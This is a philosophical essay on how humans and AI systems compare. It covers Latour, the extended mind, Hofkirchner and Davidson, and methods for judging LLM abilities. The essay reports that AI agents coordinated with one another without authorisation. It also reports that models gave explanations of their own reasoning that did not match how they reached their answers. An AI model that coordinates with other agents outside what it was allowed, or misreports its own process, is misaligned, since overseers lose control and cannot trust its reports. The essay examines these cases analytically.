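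Latour defined an actor as anything that makes a difference to a state of affairs. He used the broader word "actant" for something that makes a difference but that nobody has yet described as a definite character or thing. A hammer is an actor if hitting a nail with it differs from hitting a nail without it. Latour thought things could play many roles between fully causing an action and being mere background to it, such as allowing, encouraging, suggesting or blocking what people do. He could therefore call the hammer an actor without claiming that it makes the carpenter hit the nail.

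One of Latour's examples concerns two drivers who slow down near a school. One has seen a speed-limit sign and cares about the children, while the other has noticed a speed bump and cares about his car's suspension. Latour thinks the difference between them is large in one way, because only the first driver acts morally, but small in another, because road designers arranged for both of them to slow down. A sociologist who studied the sign and left the bump to engineers couldn't explain why traffic on that street is slow.

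Hofkirchner objects that Latour puts humans and machines on one level and so ignores how much they differ in complexity. He thinks this conceals how the interaction works and leads back to conflation, because treating the two as equals means either raising machines to the level of humans or lowering humans to the level of machines. He mentions expert systems in health care, where people may come to carry out decisions that a device has made. Suppose a doctor prescribes the drug that such a system recommends. Describing both simply as actants leaves out that only the doctor has met the patient and that only she could lose her licence over the prescription.

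Latour had already rejected this interpretation. He called symmetry between humans and non-humans "absurd" and said that being symmetric only meant not assuming in advance that people act while things merely obey causes. On this reading, symmetry is a rule about how to begin a description and implies nothing about what humans and machines are. Latour accepted that they differ, citing evidence that even two-month-old babies can tell intentional movements from unintentional ones, and commented that "a difference is not a divide". His explanation of the fence requires a difference, because a fence is only worth building if it does not tire or wander off as a shepherd might.

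I think this answers the charge that Latour equates people with things.

 

But it doesn't answer the complaint about what his descriptions leave out. "Makes a difference" applies equally to the doctor, the software and the prescription pad, so deciding who should be held responsible for a mistake requires further concepts. *What has become of critique?*, a defence of sociology against Latour, makes a related complaint. It credits his approach with analytical precision but argues that he gave up criticising society too quickly in favour of describing it neutrally.

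Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond cyborgs*, go further than Latour by making a claim about what humans and machines are. They coin the word "cybork", from "cyborg" and "work", for what people and machines do together. They locate the intelligence of AI in the practices in which people use it, and compare humans and technology to the terms of a relation, which don't exist outside that relation. They can't defend this as only a method of description, so Hofkirchner's objection applies to them with more force. A hospital can replace its software and keep its doctors, which suggests that doctors and software exist apart. Cabitza and colleagues reply that humans without any technology would be "a different animal". That may be true of technology in general, including language and fire, but it doesn't follow that a doctor and a particular program are inseparable.

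### Suchman and the photocopier

In the 1980s the anthropologist Lucy Suchman filmed people trying to use a photocopier that had a computerised help system. The designers had tried to predict what users would want to do, and the system displayed instructions based on those predictions. But the machine could detect only a few of the users' actions, such as pressing a button or opening a cover. When two users wondered aloud whether they had misunderstood an instruction, another person could have heard them and helped, but the copier could not detect their conversation and kept displaying instructions for a task they might no longer be attempting.

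Suchman returned to this work in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), which Hofkirchner lists alongside Latour's work as an example of interactivism. He associates her with the idea that agents and their surroundings form one another through what they do. But his complaint about hidden differences doesn't fit the photocopier study well. Suchman started by looking closely at the interaction between the users and the machine, and she found an inequality in it by comparing the information available to each.

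### The extended mind

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that objects outside the body can be part of a person's mind. Their first example is Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape in the imagination takes a player about a second, while rotating it on the screen with a button takes about a third of a second, including the time to choose the button. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio measured this and found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, not only to position it. Clark and Chalmers conclude that in such cases the rotation on the screen is part of the player's thinking. Their principle is that a process that would count as thinking if it happened in the head should also count when it happens outside.

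Clark and Chalmers extend this to beliefs by comparing two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

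Clark and Chalmers reject the obvious alternative, that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, because it adds an unnecessary step to every explanation of what he does. Nobody explains Inga's walk by saying she believes that the address is in her memory. They also reject the objection that Otto could lose his notebook, because Inga could lose her memory too, through drink or surgery.

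Clark and Chalmers don't think that a person believes everything she can look up. Otto's case is clear because it has four features: he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he trusts it automatically, and he wrote it down because he had accepted it earlier. They are unsure whether the fourth is necessary. They expected most people's use of the Internet to lack several of these features. Today, someone who asks a chatbot for the museum's address usually hasn't accepted the answer before and may well check it. A woman who keeps all her appointments on her phone and never questions them is much more like Otto.

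Clark and Chalmers's argument depends on a broadly functionalist idea of belief, since it treats a state's role as more important than its location. One can also object that something may affect thinking without being part of it. A glass of wine affects how Inga reasons about the museum, but nobody would call the wine part of her reasoning. Clark and Chalmers can reasonably answer that the notebook, unlike the wine, stores and supplies the particular information Otto acts on. Still, Otto has to read and understand his notebook, which is more like consulting a witness than remembering. Clark and Chalmers consider that difference shallow, but others may consider it important, depending on what they want to explain with the word "belief".

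Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, the belief is Otto's, not the notebook's. The notebook is part of what makes it true that Otto has the belief, just as part of Inga's brain is for her. Clark and Chalmers also allow that conscious experience may depend only on what happens inside the head. So the extended mind thesis gives no reason to think that a phone or a chatbot has a mind of its own, and it doesn't treat human and machine as equals.

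### AI as a relationship

In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest (2025) proposes defining AI as a relationship instead of a type of machine. By her definition, this relationship exists wherever an artefact appears to do some of the cognitive work of humans, which includes many things people don't usually call AI. Guest illustrates this with a 1931 photograph of Mary Smith, who woke dockers in east London with a peashooter. Alarm clocks took over this work, so by Guest's definition they have an AI relationship to people like Smith.

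She then distinguishes three kinds of relationship, which can overlap:

- *Enhancement* is beneficial. People who learn to use an abacus get better at mental arithmetic, and the abacus does nothing without them.
- *Replacement* is neutral. An adult who already knows how to add loses little by using a calculator.
- *Displacement* is harmful, because people lose a skill or never acquire it, and because the machine's apparent independence hides the work of other people.

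The same device can belong under more than one heading. A calculator displaces the skill of a child who hasn't learned to add yet, which is why schools restrict its use. Allowing for this is the main advantage of Guest's approach, since examining the calculator alone wouldn't show whether it was doing harm.

Guest is less careful about chatbots and image generators, all of which she classes as displacement. By her own reasoning, the classification should depend on who uses them and for what. A student who submits a chatbot's essay as his own learns very little about writing essays, but a retired engineer who asks one to explain each mistake in her Spanish may learn a good deal. Guest would point out that the engineer can't easily check the explanations. That is a drawback, but it doesn't show that the chatbot has made her Spanish worse.

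Guest also claims that AI *is* human beings in a disguised form. She compares chatbots to the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries that hid a human player inside. She is right that people often overlook the human work behind an LLM, including that of the people who wrote its training text and the badly paid workers who helped refine its answers. But the man inside the Turk chose every move, whereas nobody chooses the words of a chatbot's reply. The comparison therefore shows that chatbots depend on people, but not that people are doing the chatbots' work for them.

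### Hofkirchner's techno-social systems

Hofkirchner's alternative starts with society and puts machines inside it. Suppose villagers who draw water from a shared well with buckets install a hand pump. Pushing the handle lowers the pressure in the pipe, and water rises. Hofkirchner describes every machine as a cause-and-effect relation that people use in this way, so that the effect becomes their goal and the cause becomes the means of reaching it. The village with its pump is now what he calls a techno-social system.

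He uses two ideas to explain how its parts belong together. The first is emergence, in which a whole has features that its parts lack and that come from how the parts are related. For example, the villagers may agree on a rota for the pump and a fund for repairs, though neither the pump nor any single villager has a rota. The second is nesting, in which simpler things exist within more complex ones. The pump is nested in the life of the village, and not the other way round, because people could live there without the pump, as they used to, but there would be no pump if nobody had wanted water. This is why Hofkirchner says that humans and machines belong together without being equal. In his earlier paper he adds that joining them produces a new kind of society, not a new kind of being beyond both. He also warns that a badly designed machine can restrict people's autonomy, as when a pump that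 accepts only the water company's cards breaks up the villagers' rota.

Latour also rejects this way of thinking. He says it is like studying a battle by imagining naked soldiers beside a heap of tanks, rifles, uniforms and paperwork, and then declaring the relation between the two "dialectical". This objection works against anyone who treats society and technology as two separate things. Hofkirchner can reply that the parts in his account were never separate, since he thinks people make machines for purposes they already share. We can also distinguish things that always occur together, as when we recognize that a soldier can desert but his rifle can't.

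Hofkirchner supports his view with lists of features at three levels, which the table condenses.

| Level | What humans and machines share | Humans and society, according to Hofkirchner | Machines, according to Hofkirchner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Both are physical things | Organise themselves; form larger wholes with new features; are not strictly determined | Can't organise themselves; consist of mechanically connected modules; are strictly deterministic |
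| Biotic (to do with life) | Machines may contain living parts | Maintain themselves; make choices; can match the complexity of other systems and so control them | Can't maintain themselves; can't choose; are under the control of organisms |
| Social | Machines are products of society | Create and change social relations; provide common goods; drive social change; reflect on society; turn one of its possible futures into reality | Support people in these activities but don't carry them out as actors |

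Hofkirchner's theory is meant to state both identity and difference, but his table is lopsided. Almost all the shared features it lists would also be true of a wooden spoon, which is physical, once contained living cells and is a product of society. He doesn't list any shared mental or cognitive capacities. Yet Capraro, who also worries about picturing humans as machines, accepts that both people and LLMs predict, generalise and recombine what they have learned. Someone could adopt Hofkirchner's general approach and produce a very different table.

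### Davidson's anomalous monism

The philosopher Donald Davidson combined identity and difference in another way. He was writing about mental and physical events, not about humans and machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* sets out his argument in terms of three principles. Fitz and Gumm describe these as apparently contradictory:

1. Some mental events cause physical events, or are caused by them. A woman sees rain, decides to take an umbrella and picks one up.
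2. Where one event causes another, a strict law covers them, meaning a law without exceptions.
3. There are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events as such.

If decisions cause movements and causes require strict laws, it seems there must be strict laws about decisions, which the third principle denies. Davidson's solution was that laws apply to events under particular descriptions. The same event can be both "her decision to take an umbrella" and some complicated activity in her brain, and a strict law can cover it under the second description but not the first. Because the event has a physical description, it is a physical event. "Monism" refers to this identity of mental and physical events, and "anomalous" means that the mental isn't subject to strict laws.

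Davidson believed the third principle because of how people explain one another. We can say the woman took the umbrella because of the rain only if we assume a great deal else about her, for example that she dislikes getting wet and doesn't think the umbrella is broken. If she leaves it behind, we revise some of these assumptions so that she still seems reasonable, a standard physicists don't apply to a falling stone.

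Davidson's critics objected that his view leaves the mental with no causal role. If a strict physical law explains why the umbrella moved, it seems irrelevant that the cause was also a decision. Davidson replied that causation holds between events however anyone describes them. Since the decision *is* the brain event, it causes whatever the brain event causes. Many philosophers still want to know whether the decision had its effect *because* it was a decision to take an umbrella.

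The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* classes Davidson's view as a type of property dualism, because it combines one kind of event with two irreducible kinds of description. It is more exact than Hofkirchner's view, since it specifies what is identical (the event) and what differs (the descriptions and their relation to laws). Hofkirchner finds the difference between humans and machines in what they are made of and how they are organised, but Davidson's three principles do not mention nerve cells or life. If an event in a computer also deserved a mental description, Davidson's argument would apply to it equally. One can therefore reject the reduction of mental descriptions to physical ones without drawing any line between humans and machines.

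### Are machines strictly deterministic?

Hofkirchner does draw that line, and three of the claims he bases it on can be compared with present AI systems. The first is that machines are strictly deterministic, so the same starting point always leads to the same result.

An LLM seems to be a counterexample, because the program usually chooses each token with some randomness. Suppose the text so far is "I'd like a cup of", and the network gives "tea" a probability of 60 per cent, "coffee" 30 per cent and "soup" 10 per cent. The program generates a random number between 0 and 100 and picks "tea" if the number is below 60, "coffee" if it is between 60 and 90, and "soup" if it is higher. So two people who type the same words can get different replies.

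However, most programs produce their "random" numbers by applying a formula to a starting number called a seed. Repeating the calculation with the same seed would normally give the same reply, so Hofkirchner can still say that the system is deterministic. Rounding is another source of variation. A computer that keeps only three digits will get 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. Large systems divide their sums among many processors, and the order of addition can change from one run to the next. This makes replies harder to reproduce, but it doesn't show that the physical causes left the result open.

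But engineers can also take random numbers from radioactive decay, which is random on the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics. A machine that chooses its tokens this way isn't strictly deterministic, so the claim is false as a general statement. Hofkirchner also defines machines more cautiously, as mechanisms that people have made to work "as strictly deterministic as possible". That definition fits a calculator but not an LLM, whose developers add randomness because it often improves the replies.

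Hofkirchner could answer that he meant more than randomness. He thinks the absence of strict determinism in humans and societies lets genuinely new things emerge, which doesn't happen with dice. That is a fair point, but it means the important difference is whether a system can develop new organisation of its own, not whether it is deterministic.

### Can machines organise themselves?

Hofkirchner says that self-organising systems build up order by using free energy (energy available to do work) and giving off the used energy, and that machines can't do this.

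Before training, a neural network's weights are typically random numbers, and its output is useless. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, using a lot of electricity and giving off a lot of heat, until the network is highly ordered. Nobody decides in advance what each part of the network will do. For example, networks trained on photographs often develop units that respond to edges at a particular angle. By Hofkirchner's wording, this looks like self-organisation.

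He could object that the network doesn't organise *itself*, because people choose its design, its data and the measure of success. But outside help doesn't normally rule out self-organisation. If a cook heats a thin layer of oil evenly from below, the oil can form a regular pattern of small circulating cells. Physicists call this self-organisation even though the cook supplied the pan and the heat. A better objection is that the oil has no target, whereas the training software follows an explicit instruction to reduce the network's errors. That difference makes training an intermediate case, but not a clear example of organisation imposed from outside.

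The claim is much stronger if it concerns self-maintenance, which Hofkirchner lists separately among the features of living things. An animal uses food to repair and replace the parts it needs to find more food. An LLM does nothing comparable. Software agents can restart a crashed program, but people build the chips, replace the broken ones and keep the power on. Present AI systems therefore form new patterns without maintaining themselves. Bickhard's theory gives a reason to care about this difference. He traces the standards by which an action counts as a success or a failure to processes that, like living bodies, need a constant supply of energy to stay away from equilibrium. But he doesn't conclude that only organisms can have such standards.

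### Could a machine be an actor?

Hofkirchner's boldest claim is that AI "is not and will never be" an actor or a property of one. He thinks AI can connect people and increase the intelligence of society, but can't become independent. Whether he is right depends on what "actor" means.

By Latour's definition he is wrong, because an AI system makes a difference to what people do. But a speed bump does too, so meeting the definition tells us very little about AI.

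On a more demanding definition, an actor pursues a goal through many steps and adjusts its behaviour to what others do. Speed bumps and calculators don't meet this definition, but some AI agents appear to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had coordinated with one another without authorisation. The coordination is better evidence that they are actors than the lack of authorisation, because each agent has to respond to what the others are doing. Lack of authorisation isn't enough, since a faulty sprinkler can flood an office without anyone's permission. Hofkirchner might say that the agents were still only carrying out their builders' purposes, but it is hard to see whose purpose unauthorised coordination served.

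Hofkirchner defines actors more narrowly, as living, autonomous beings who create and change social relations together and reflect on them. Present AI systems aren't actors in this sense, because they aren't alive and don't maintain themselves. If we leave out the requirement of life, the answer is less clear. When two companies let software agents negotiate a contract, the agents help to settle who owes what to whom. But the companies owe the money, and a court would hold them liable if they didn't pay. Nobody can sue an agent, or release it from a debt as Marta released Tom. So present agents influence social relations without having obligations of their own. In that respect, Hofkirchner's description of them as supporting human actors is still accurate.

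None of this justifies the word "never", because machines may later gain what they lack today, and laws about who can own property or sign a contract have changed before. Hofkirchner can rule out machines as actors permanently only by defining them as strictly deterministic and controlled from outside. If someone built a device that repaired itself, chose its own goals and took on obligations that people recognised, Hofkirchner would have to admit that it was an actor or deny that it was a machine.

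## Whether similar behaviour shows similar inner workings

AI agents can coordinate with one another, as people do, but they may do it in a different way. The same question arises for almost every capacity that people ascribe to machines. Projection usually rests on the inference that a machine works as we do because it behaves as we do. Denial often rests on the inference that a machine must lack a capacity because it fails where people succeed. Neither inference is deductively valid, but both can provide good evidence in the right circumstances.

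### What a passed test is worth

Psychologists use a story to test whether a child understands that other people can be mistaken. Maxi puts his chocolate in the blue cupboard and goes out. While he is away, someone moves it to the green cupboard. The child has to say where Maxi will look. If she says "blue", she has apparently kept track of what Maxi believes as well as where the chocolate is. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) report that LLMs also do well on many tests of this kind.

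Even if anything that tracks beliefs will say "blue", a model that says "blue" may not track beliefs. Concluding that it does is like concluding that a table is a dog because dogs have four legs. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes two common ways a model can reach the answer without tracking beliefs. The test and its answer may have been in the training text, or the model may have worked out the answer from similar questions, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls "approximate retrieval".

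The argument from failure has a different flaw. To conclude from the answer "green" that a model can't track beliefs, we must assume that anything able to track beliefs would always pass the test. The argument is then valid, but the assumption is false. A child who understands that Maxi is mistaken may still fail because the wording of the question confuses her.

Neither result proves anything by itself, so it helps to ask how much each should change one's mind. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher gives a probability of 0.2 to a model tracking beliefs as people do, and 0.8 to it only matching patterns in text. She thinks a belief-tracker would pass Maxi's story with probability 0.9, and a pattern-matcher with probability 0.6 because the story is so well known. The model passes. She then gives it an independent, reworded test, which she thinks a belief-tracker would again pass with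 probability 0.9, but a pattern-matcher with probability only 0.1. The model passes that too. The table shows the expected results for 100 such models.

| Stage | Belief-trackers | Pattern-matchers | Probability that a remaining model tracks beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 20 | 80 | 0.20 |
| Passed Maxi's story | 18 | 48 | 0.27 |
| Passed the reworded test as well | 16.2 | 4.8 | 0.77 |

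Passing Maxi's story barely changes the researcher's estimate because most pattern-matchers pass it, but passing the reworded test changes it a great deal because hardly any do. If she only renames Maxi and turns the chocolate into a biscuit, a pattern-matcher that passed before will probably pass again, and she will have learned almost nothing. A better variation gives the cupboards transparent doors. Maxi can now see where the chocolate is, so the right answer is "green". Models have sometimes applied the familiar solution to altered stories like this, in which nobody holds a false belief.

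Her estimate of 0.77 also depends on there being only two possibilities. A model might track beliefs reliably by a method people don't use, and could then pass both tests as easily as a person. Tests can only separate hypotheses that predict different behaviour, so she would have good evidence that the model isn't pattern-matching, but not yet that it works the way people do.

A failure can be as informative as a success, or much less so. If the model had failed Maxi's story, it would have been one of 34 failing models, two of them belief-trackers, and the researcher's estimate that it tracks beliefs would have dropped from 0.20 to about 0.06. But if the test had required an answer in a format that models handle badly, so that a belief-tracker passed with probability 0.3 and a pattern-matcher with probability 0.1, a failure would have lowered her estimate only to about 0.16.

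These probabilities can differ between people and machines for the same test. A teacher who hears a pupil correctly define an ABAB rhyme scheme can be fairly sure that the pupil could continue a verse in that scheme. Mancoridis and colleagues found that LLMs sometimes give a correct definition and then fail to apply it in ways that no human who could give the definition would. They named this "Potemkin understanding", after fake villages made only of facades. The pupil's definition is good evidence because of what we know about people, and we can't simply apply that knowledge to LLMs.

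Vafa and colleagues found something similar with models trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. The models predicted the next turn almost perfectly on ordinary journeys, which might suggest that they contained something like a map. But their performance collapsed when the researchers introduced valid but unusual detours, and a street map reconstructed from their predictions was full of impossible streets and flyovers.

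### When a failure hides an ability

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction to explain why people who know English well sometimes say "swimmed" or get lost in a long sentence. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) recommends the distinction for comparing people with machines, because researchers who study infants and animals already depend on it.

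Babies drop their favourite toys as though they didn't know that objects fall. Yet when psychologists put on a puppet show for them, they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They apparently expect the floating object to fall, and they drop their toys because they can't control their hands. But removing an obstacle doesn't always reveal a hidden ability. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee they named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar, which Firestone regards as much better evidence of a real difference than his failure to speak.

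Firestone applies the same reasoning to neural networks that classify photographs. Changes too small for people to see could make such a network call an orange a power drill. The network receives the exact numbers in the digital file, whereas a person sees the picture on a screen and through eyes that lose fine detail. This difference in input weakens the conclusion, drawn by some researchers, that machines must process images in an astonishingly different way. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that still fooled them. When they altered a picture of a cat so that these networks called it a dog, the picture acquired doglike features, and people who saw it only briefly also called it a dog.

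Researchers can also test people under a machine's limitations. Some networks confidently label a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle". A person would never say that, but people are free to say "bars and swirls", while the network has to choose from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from the network's labels, they picked the network's answer more often than chance would predict.

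The experiments show that two striking differences in behaviour between people and these networks had partly superficial causes. This removes some of the evidence for a deep difference, but neither experiment shows that people and the networks see in the same way.

Firestone's account of another case is less convincing. When shown a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, people said "cat" but many networks said "elephant". Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on pictures in which texture didn't indicate the right answer, and those networks relied on shape. Firestone says that networks could have used shape all along but had no need to. But training changes a network's weights, so this result shows what a network of that design can learn, not what the original network could do.

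Firestone also describes a difference that persisted in a fair comparison. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, a task that people find trivial, and all nine performed at about the level of guessing. Kim and colleagues blamed a fundamental limitation of feedforward networks, in which signals travel in one direction only. A year after Firestone's article, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, concluded that feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks. They distinguish a mechanism that is sufficient for a task from one that is necessary. If a network without feedback succeeds, feedback isn't necessary for the task, but human brains may still use it.

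### Obstacles for language models

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, extend the argument to LLMs. They avoid the word "knowledge", which might seem to apply only to people, and define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard for a task under ideal conditions. They name two ways of underrating that capacity. "Auxiliary oversight" is assuming that a model lacks an ability whenever it fails a test of it. "Mechanistic chauvinism" is assuming that a model isn't really competent if it succeeds by a method unlike ours.

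An auxiliary obstacle can be as ordinary as having to answer a question. To test whether a model is sensitive to English grammar, one can show it "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and tell it to answer "1" or "2" according to which is better. One can also leave out the question and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Hu and Frank found that the two methods give different results, and that comparing probabilities often gives better ones. The question requires an explicit judgement about language, which is a different skill from using language correctly. Many people always say "every child has" but would struggle to explain why.

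A model may also fail a test because it has too little computation available. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can repeat an internal calculation before it answers. It had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who tried to make lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, "but had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". With few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and with more it favoured "glow sticks". Anyone who tested it only at the low setting would have concluded that it couldn't solve the problem.

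A network can have an ability that its behaviour doesn't show, because something else in the network interferes with it. Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that learned clock arithmetic, in which nine plus five makes two on a twelve-hour clock. The network had developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier kept interfering until later in training. A test of its behaviour during that period would have missed the method.

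### The study of nested grammar

A dispute about grammar shows how much unequal conditions can matter. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are", "are" has to agree with "keys" and "holds" with "man", although "cabinet" stands between "man" and "holds". Chomsky and his followers regard this ability to put one clause inside another as central to human language.

Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that the language model GPT-2-XL handled short nested clauses almost perfectly, but adding three words such as "near the cabinet" made it do worse than chance. People did better, and the researchers concluded that models of this type were fundamentally limited.

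According to Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, the people and the models were tested differently. The people received instructions, examples, practice and feedback, while the models received only the sentences. In 2023 Andrew Lampinen gave a different model, Chinchilla, several example sentences before each question, and it then outperformed the people even in the hardest conditions. Lampinen also reanalysed the human results and found that, even after training, people seemed to do little better than chance on the first few difficult sentences they met.

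The examples probably helped Chinchilla show grammar it already knew rather than teaching it that grammar. A handful of sentences can easily convey what the experimenter wants, but they can hardly teach a system how English clauses fit together if it doesn't already know. The objection that the examples taught the grammar would also apply to the people. The study shows that the earlier comparison gave no good reason to think that language models as such couldn't handle the sentences, though it can't show that Chinchilla processed them as people do. All of these models are now old, and the study is mainly useful as a warning about method.

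### The Apple puzzles

Researchers at Apple started a similar argument in June 2025 with the paper *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested "reasoning models", which are LLMs trained to write out long working before they answer, on puzzles of gradually increasing difficulty. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs need 31 moves, ten need 1,023 and fifteen need 32,767. The models had to list every move. They managed small towers, but beyond a certain size their accuracy collapsed to zero. Many readers took this as proof that the models had never really reasoned.

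Alex Lawsen answered within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He argued that a complete list of moves for the larger towers wouldn't fit within the limit on how much text a model can write in one reply. When he asked models for a short program that would print the moves, they did well even with fifteen discs. In another puzzle, a small boat has to carry people across a river under certain restrictions. Lawsen pointed out that some versions of it had no solution, though the Apple researchers had counted the models as failing them.

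Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, and his general point is fair. Someone who explains how to solve the Tower of Hanoi but declines to write down 32,767 moves hasn't shown that they can't solve it. But the limit on length doesn't explain everything the Apple researchers found. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote less working, even though they had plenty of room. The models did no better when the researchers gave them the correct procedure. One model could list the 31 moves for a five-disc Tower of Hanoi but failed a river-crossing puzzle that needs only 11.

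The program isn't conclusive either, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise for students of programming, and a model may have recalled the solution. The results suggest that these models had the method available but could not carry it out reliably for long. That is a real weakness, but people share it. Very few of us could write out 1,023 moves without a slip, and nobody would conclude that we can't reason. The models date from the first half of 2025, so the exact sizes at which they failed are of little use for judging current systems.

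### Excuses that can be tested

If every failure can be excused, no failure will ever count as evidence. A dispute about analogies illustrates this danger. Webb and colleagues gave LLMs puzzles in which one string of letters changes and the solver has to change another in the same way. For example, if ABC becomes ABD, then MNO should become MNP. The models did at least as well as the average person. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did much worse with a reordered alphabet, and concluded that the models have no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting positions in the unfamiliar alphabet, which LLMs do badly unless they can run a program to help.

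Millière and Rathkopf accept that people also have to keep count in these puzzles, but suggest that counting hampers a model more than it hampers a person who can glance back at the alphabet on the page. They call a demand auxiliary if it makes performance worse and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. The second condition is hard to apply here, because someone could reasonably hold that finding the next item in an unfamiliar order is part of seeing the analogy rather than an auxiliary demand.

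But this excuse can be tested. If counting is the problem, the model should also do badly on counting tasks that involve no analogy, and it should recover most of what it lost when it can use a program to count. If neither happens, the excuse fails. Such a test would meet Firestone's requirement that researchers either accommodate such constraints or argue that they make no relevant difference.

### Standards that people would not meet

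An unfair comparison can also come from an inflated idea of what people do. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation". In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013) he describes it as the combined mistake of defining a psychological term so that only human-level ability counts and exaggerating how able people typically are.

His main example is whether chimpanzees understand what others see and think. Chimpanzees respond appropriately to what a rival can see when they compete for food, but they have largely failed to do so when they have to cooperate. Some researchers count the competitive success as a limited understanding of minds. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues don't, because they require an ability to reason about mental states across very different situations. Yet Povinelli has conceded that people don't use this ability in most of their everyday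 dealings with one another, so most everyday understanding between people wouldn't meet the standard he and his colleagues set either.

Buckner recommends David Hume's rule that we should explain a mental operation common to people and animals in the same way for both. He also reports that researchers have often compared captive chimpanzees with free-ranging humans, or apes on their own with children whose parents were nearby. Someone who assumes that people use their abilities everywhere without help won't think these differences are important.

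The bias is easy to find in judgements about LLMs. Millière suggests that critics may expect near-perfect accuracy from a model while dismissing human errors as slips. BLiMP, a large test of English grammar, pairs correct sentences with incorrect ones across 67 kinds of contrast. GPT-2 chose the expected sentence 81.5 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 88.6 per cent for an individual person. Anyone who required 100 per cent would have to conclude that people don't know English grammar. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner complains that researchers have been very sceptical about the scores of artificial systems but have hardly questioned how they select and score the human performance used for comparison.

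De Waal's term anthropodenial refers to dismissing a similarity between humans and other animals that may well be real. Someone can make this mistake with an accurate view of people, by refusing to look for their abilities elsewhere. Anthropofabulation involves an inflated view of people, so even someone who looks very carefully may be looking for something that people rarely have.

A demanding standard is sometimes the right one. A hospital that wants to know whether a program can replace its best radiologist should compare the two. Buckner accepts studying exceptional performance, but objects to treating it as the only genuine form of an ability and then concluding that a chimpanzee or a network lacks the ability entirely.

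### A correct answer by another route

Mechanistic chauvinism arises only when a machine succeeds, and researchers now have direct evidence of a model succeeding in an unfamiliar way. Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

One set of components in Claude's network estimated the sum. Another computed only the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in six plus a number ending in nine gives a number ending in five. The network then combined the two results. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for instance, only 95 ends in five. Claude did this without carrying a one, the method children learn at school. The researchers checked their account of Claude's method by interfering with components and observing how the answer changed.

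When researchers asked Claude how it had got 95 in an addition problem, it described the school method, including carrying the one, but it had used a different method. It had presumably learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and learned to do addition separately, because this helped it predict the numbers that came next. So the right answer and the model's own explanation were both poor evidence that it had added the way people are taught to.

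Asking people how they think has similar problems. Van Duijn and colleagues cite experiments reviewed by Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. They compare these with a study by Turpin and colleagues, who gave LLMs multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer always came first. The models started to favour the first answer to new questions, but their explanations generally gave other reasons and didn't mention its position.

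Whether Claude can add is a different question from whether it adds the way we were taught. Millière and Rathkopf would decide whether it can add by how general its method is. A network with a general method would be competent, however strange the method looked, but one that only stored a table of sums and answers would not, because it couldn't answer a sum that wasn't in the table. This criterion is sensible and fits how we treat people. Many adults would add 36 and 59 by adding 60 and subtracting one, and we would still say they can add.

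The evidence on LLMs is mixed by that criterion. Anthropic found that the component for six plus nine was also active in tasks that don't look like sums, such as working out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. That suggests the model has more than a memorised list. But Nikankin and colleagues found that other LLMs do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rules that each cover a narrow numerical pattern. These rules could be very reliable for small numbers and useless for long ones. Children who have learned to carry can, with patience, add numbers of any length, because the same step works for every column. It isn't chauvinistic for a critic to say that a model lacks this ability and to test it on long numbers without a calculator.

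### What would settle a comparison

It would help to say first which of Marr's levels the comparison concerns: the task, the procedure or the physical parts. Claude's unusual procedure for addition shows that it doesn't add as a schoolchild does, but this doesn't count against the claim that it can add.

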